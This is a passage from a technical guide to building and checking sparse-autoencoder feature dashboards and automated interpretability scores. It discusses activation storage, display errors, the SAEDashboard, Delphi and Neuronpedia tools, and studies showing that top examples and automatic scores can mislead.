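The sparse version can be stored in token order, with each value indexed by its latent's number, or in latent order, with each value indexed by its token's row number in the corpus. Latent order suits dashboards because each latent's values sit in one block, which averages 23 MB. Token order is better for finding every latent that is active in a given text.

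Unlike a top-20 list, a full index lets a researcher look at weak activations, draw a new random sample, or find latents that tend to be active together. It also lets them remove duplicates or compare two parts of the corpus without running the model again.

If 384 GB is too much, the streaming code can also collect a small random sample. It assigns each activation a random number and keeps the 20 activations with the highest random numbers for each latent and range of strength. The merging code stays the same. However, the researcher has to choose the ranges before the run, without knowing each latent's maximum activation.

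### The parts of a dashboard

| Part | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | The strongest tokens, with surrounding text | Suggesting a meaning |
| Lower ranges | Random examples from, say, ten ranges of strength | Finding uses that the top examples lack |
| Histogram | Counts of the nonzero values | Seeing whether the top examples are outliers |
| Firing rate | Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Ruling out meanings that are too rare or too common |
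| Promoted tokens | Tokens whose logits the latent raises most | Guessing its effect on the output |

The promoted tokens come from the weights alone. In a model with RMSNorm, the direct effect of latent $i$ on the logit of token $v$ is proportional to

$$\langle \gamma \odot w_i^{\text{dec}},\ W_U[v]\rangle$$

where $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder column and $\gamma$ is the scale of the final normalisation. Leaving out $\gamma$ gives a different ranking, unless weight processing has already folded it into $W_U$. The formula also ignores everything the later layers do with the latent, so for an early layer the list can look random even if the latent has a clear meaning.

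Each example needs a context window, such as 20 tokens on either side of the peak, and the display usually shades every token by its activation. The top-20 list doesn't contain the neighbouring values, so the code has to run the model again on the selected texts. For 16,384 latents and texts of 128 tokens, this is at most 42 million tokens, about 4% of the original billion. The rerun has to start at the beginning of each text, because running the window alone removes the earlier context and changes the activations. Comparing the new peak with the stored one also checks the document ID and position, since an error in either almost always gives a different value.

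### Errors in the display

Web text contains many copies of the same licence or cookie notice, and twenty copies among the top examples can look like strong evidence that a feature has a very specific meaning. The code can compare the tokens around each activation peak and keep one copy of each window. It helps to collect 200 examples in order to show 20, so that others can replace the duplicates.

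One long document can also fill the list. The code above prevents this by taking one token per text, but only if each document is a single row. If the loader splits documents into pieces, the pieces need a shared document ID, and the final step should keep only each document's piece with the highest activation.

When highlights are off by one token, the cause is usually a start marker that the display drops from the tokens but not from the activations. Python's `zip` function pairs the two lists and ignores the leftover value, so every highlight lands one token too late. A latent for the word "security" then seems to respond to whatever follows it. Calling `zip(tokens, values, strict=True)` raises an error when the lengths differ. Checking a few latents that respond to a single word also reveals the shift.

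Special tokens can fill most of a list because their activations are often huge, so most displays exclude them. Recording how often each latent is active on them is still useful, because otherwise a latent that responds only to start markers will look dead.

The corpus should resemble what the model normally processes. For example, a chat model may have latents that track whose turn it is. On plain web text without a chat template, these may never activate, or may activate only weakly and on unrepresentative examples.

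### SAEDashboard, Delphi and Neuronpedia

SAEDashboard produces feature pages for any SAE in the SAELens library. It grew out of Callum McDougall's `sae_vis`, which copied the design of Anthropic's published dashboards. The version 0.7.3 example on the package page (Decode Research, *SAEDashboard*, 2024) processes 256 latents of a GPT-2 SAE in groups of 64 and saves the results as an HTML file. At that group size, 16,384 latents need 256 groups, so the code should reuse the model's activations between groups.

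The example loads GPT-2 through HookedTransformer, which the TransformerLens developers plan to remove. The tool also supports cross-layer transcoders, one layer at a time. For these, the researcher has to supply the hook point's TransformerLens name, which usually differs from the name in the transcoder's configuration.

EleutherAI's Delphi interprets latents automatically. One language model reads a latent's examples and writes an explanation, and a second model uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other texts. According to its package page, *Automated Interpretability*, Delphi stores a sparse index of activations, locations and tokens, and splits the files by latent. It then divides each latent's examples into a set for writing the explanation and a set for testing it.

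The page recommends caching at least 10 million tokens. This is enough for common latents, but a latent active on one token in a million would have only about ten examples to divide between the two sets. The page's example runs Pythia-160M on a dataset named after another model, SmolLM2, so it's sensible to replace the default with text closer to the training data of the model being studied.

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to look at latents that someone else has already processed. It hosts over five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and covers SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 31B. Its feature pages show top activations, promoted tokens and activation density. Visitors can search over 50 million latents by the meaning of their explanations, or run their own text and see which latents respond. The site has been open source since March 2025, according to its blog,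 *The Residual Stream*.

Each feature page also has a box where visitors can test the feature on their own text. If the top examples suggest that a feature detects song titles, a visitor can type song titles in new contexts, and then similar sentences without any. This tests the guess better than reading more of the top examples, because the visitor can choose sentences that could prove it wrong.

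### When the corpus changes a neuron's apparent meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that top examples can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads whole sentences at once. They then looked at final-layer neurons, using the vector at a marker that BERT places before each sentence.

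Among Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear explanation that was probably wrong.

The researchers then labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators looked at each set.

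| Sentences shown | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Ten random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a coherent set of top ten texts doesn't show that the model uses a direction for anything. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

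Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of the data. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four corpora also occupy separate regions, so a different group of sentences lies furthest along a given direction in each. Some patterns probably also came from annotator error.

The study examined neurons in an old model, so its numbers may not apply to SAE latents. Researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Both checks are still easy to repeat for an SAE. A researcher can build the top-20 list separately for two or three corpora and include some random directions among the latents that people label.

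### SAEs on random transformers also score well

Automatic scores have a problem similar to that of human labels, though they seem more objective. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with three untrained versions. One version had the weights from before training began. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embedding and unembedding.

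A control used the trained model but replaced a token's embedding with new random noise each time the token appeared. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents and then tried to recognise correctly marked tokens from the explanations, a test known as fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random models were far closer to each other than to the control's.

Some interpretability researchers replied that this is to be expected. Even a random transformer gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn latents that respond to one word, and these are the easiest kind to explain. The paper's examples support the reply. The paper shows nine latents from the untrained versions of Pythia-6.9B, and each latent's top examples all contain the same token, such as "trainers", "tasks" or "Stark".

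Heap and colleagues measured this difference too. For each latent, they calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each token $t$ in the top examples, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained Pythia-6.9B had latents with both high entropy and high scores. Adding entropy to a dashboard takes almost no work and helps separate word detectors from latents that need a more interesting explanation.

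The revised version of the paper says the result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features. This is a more careful and better reading than the first version's suggestion that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model computes. A high average score isn't evidence of learned computation unless the same pipeline gives a random model a clearly lower score.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did the reverse, using a trained language model but keeping parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. One version let each decoder column move only a limited distance from its starting point, and it scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The small difference is less surprising given that the encoder, which determines which texts activate a latent, was still free to learn. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test, and only about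 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when it was frozen.

### How sampling changes explanations and scores

Suppose a latent activates strongly on "security" in texts about computers and weakly on "security" in texts about finance, and 80% of its activations are the weak ones. A model that reads only the top examples will describe the latent as "computer security".

The score then depends on the test examples. With 50 of the strongest texts and 50 random inactive ones, the explanation is right every time and scores 1.0. If the 50 active texts are instead a random sample of all active texts, 40 of them are about finance, and the explanation is wrong for those and scores 0.6. An explanation written from examples at all strengths would probably be "the word security", which scores well on both tests.

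Published scores use different rules for choosing texts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests each neuron on 10 inactive texts and 10 active ones. It samples the active texts in proportion to activation strength, which favours strong examples. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* writes explanations from up to 15 top examples but tests them on 50 texts of varying strength and 50 inactive ones. Scores from the two setups aren't comparable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Delphi, gives guidelines for writing explanations that hold for a broader set of activating texts.

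Texts that don't activate the feature are also useful, but random ones are usually about something unrelated. If a feature activates on computer security, even an explanation as vague as "text about technology" would separate the active texts from random inactive ones. Delphi can search for inactive texts that resemble the active ones and show some of them to the model that writes the explanation. These hard negatives lower the score of vague explanations.

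van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time, and calculated the share of variance that came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent always gets the same score, and a value near 0 means that one run says almost nothing about which latents will score well in the next. These are the values for detection, the test in which a model decides whether a whole text activates the latent.

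| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four tests they tried, but the ten best latents from one random draw still overlapped with those from another no more reliably than chance. Fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of change. It was the main test in Heap and colleagues' random-transformer study, although they got similar results with detection.

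Each corpus had only 320,000 tokens, in 10,000 sequences of 32. Many latents would have few examples in so little text, so larger samples would probably give steadier scores. Scores can also differ between corpora for real reasons, since a latent for program code should do badly on Wikipedia. But the ten best latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 also overlapped less than expected by chance, although both corpora are general collections of text.

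These findings are consistent with Chanin's audit, described earlier, in which the average score of one SAE barely moved between seeds. With 20 test texts and a true accuracy of 0.87, chance alone gives one latent's score a standard error of about 0.075. Averaging over 100 latents reduces this to 0.0075. So the average can be precise even when the ranking of individual latents is mostly noise.

Small differences between SAEs still need care, because van der Ben and colleagues found that pipeline choices together caused more variance than the type of SAE on every test. Two SAEs are comparable only if the corpus, sampling rule, explaining model and scoring model are the same, and the comparison should include several random draws. When choosing individual latents for steering or circuit analysis, it's safer to use the score only to make a shortlist. The researcher should then read examples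 from all activation strengths, try new sentences, and test by intervention whether the latent affects the output as expected.
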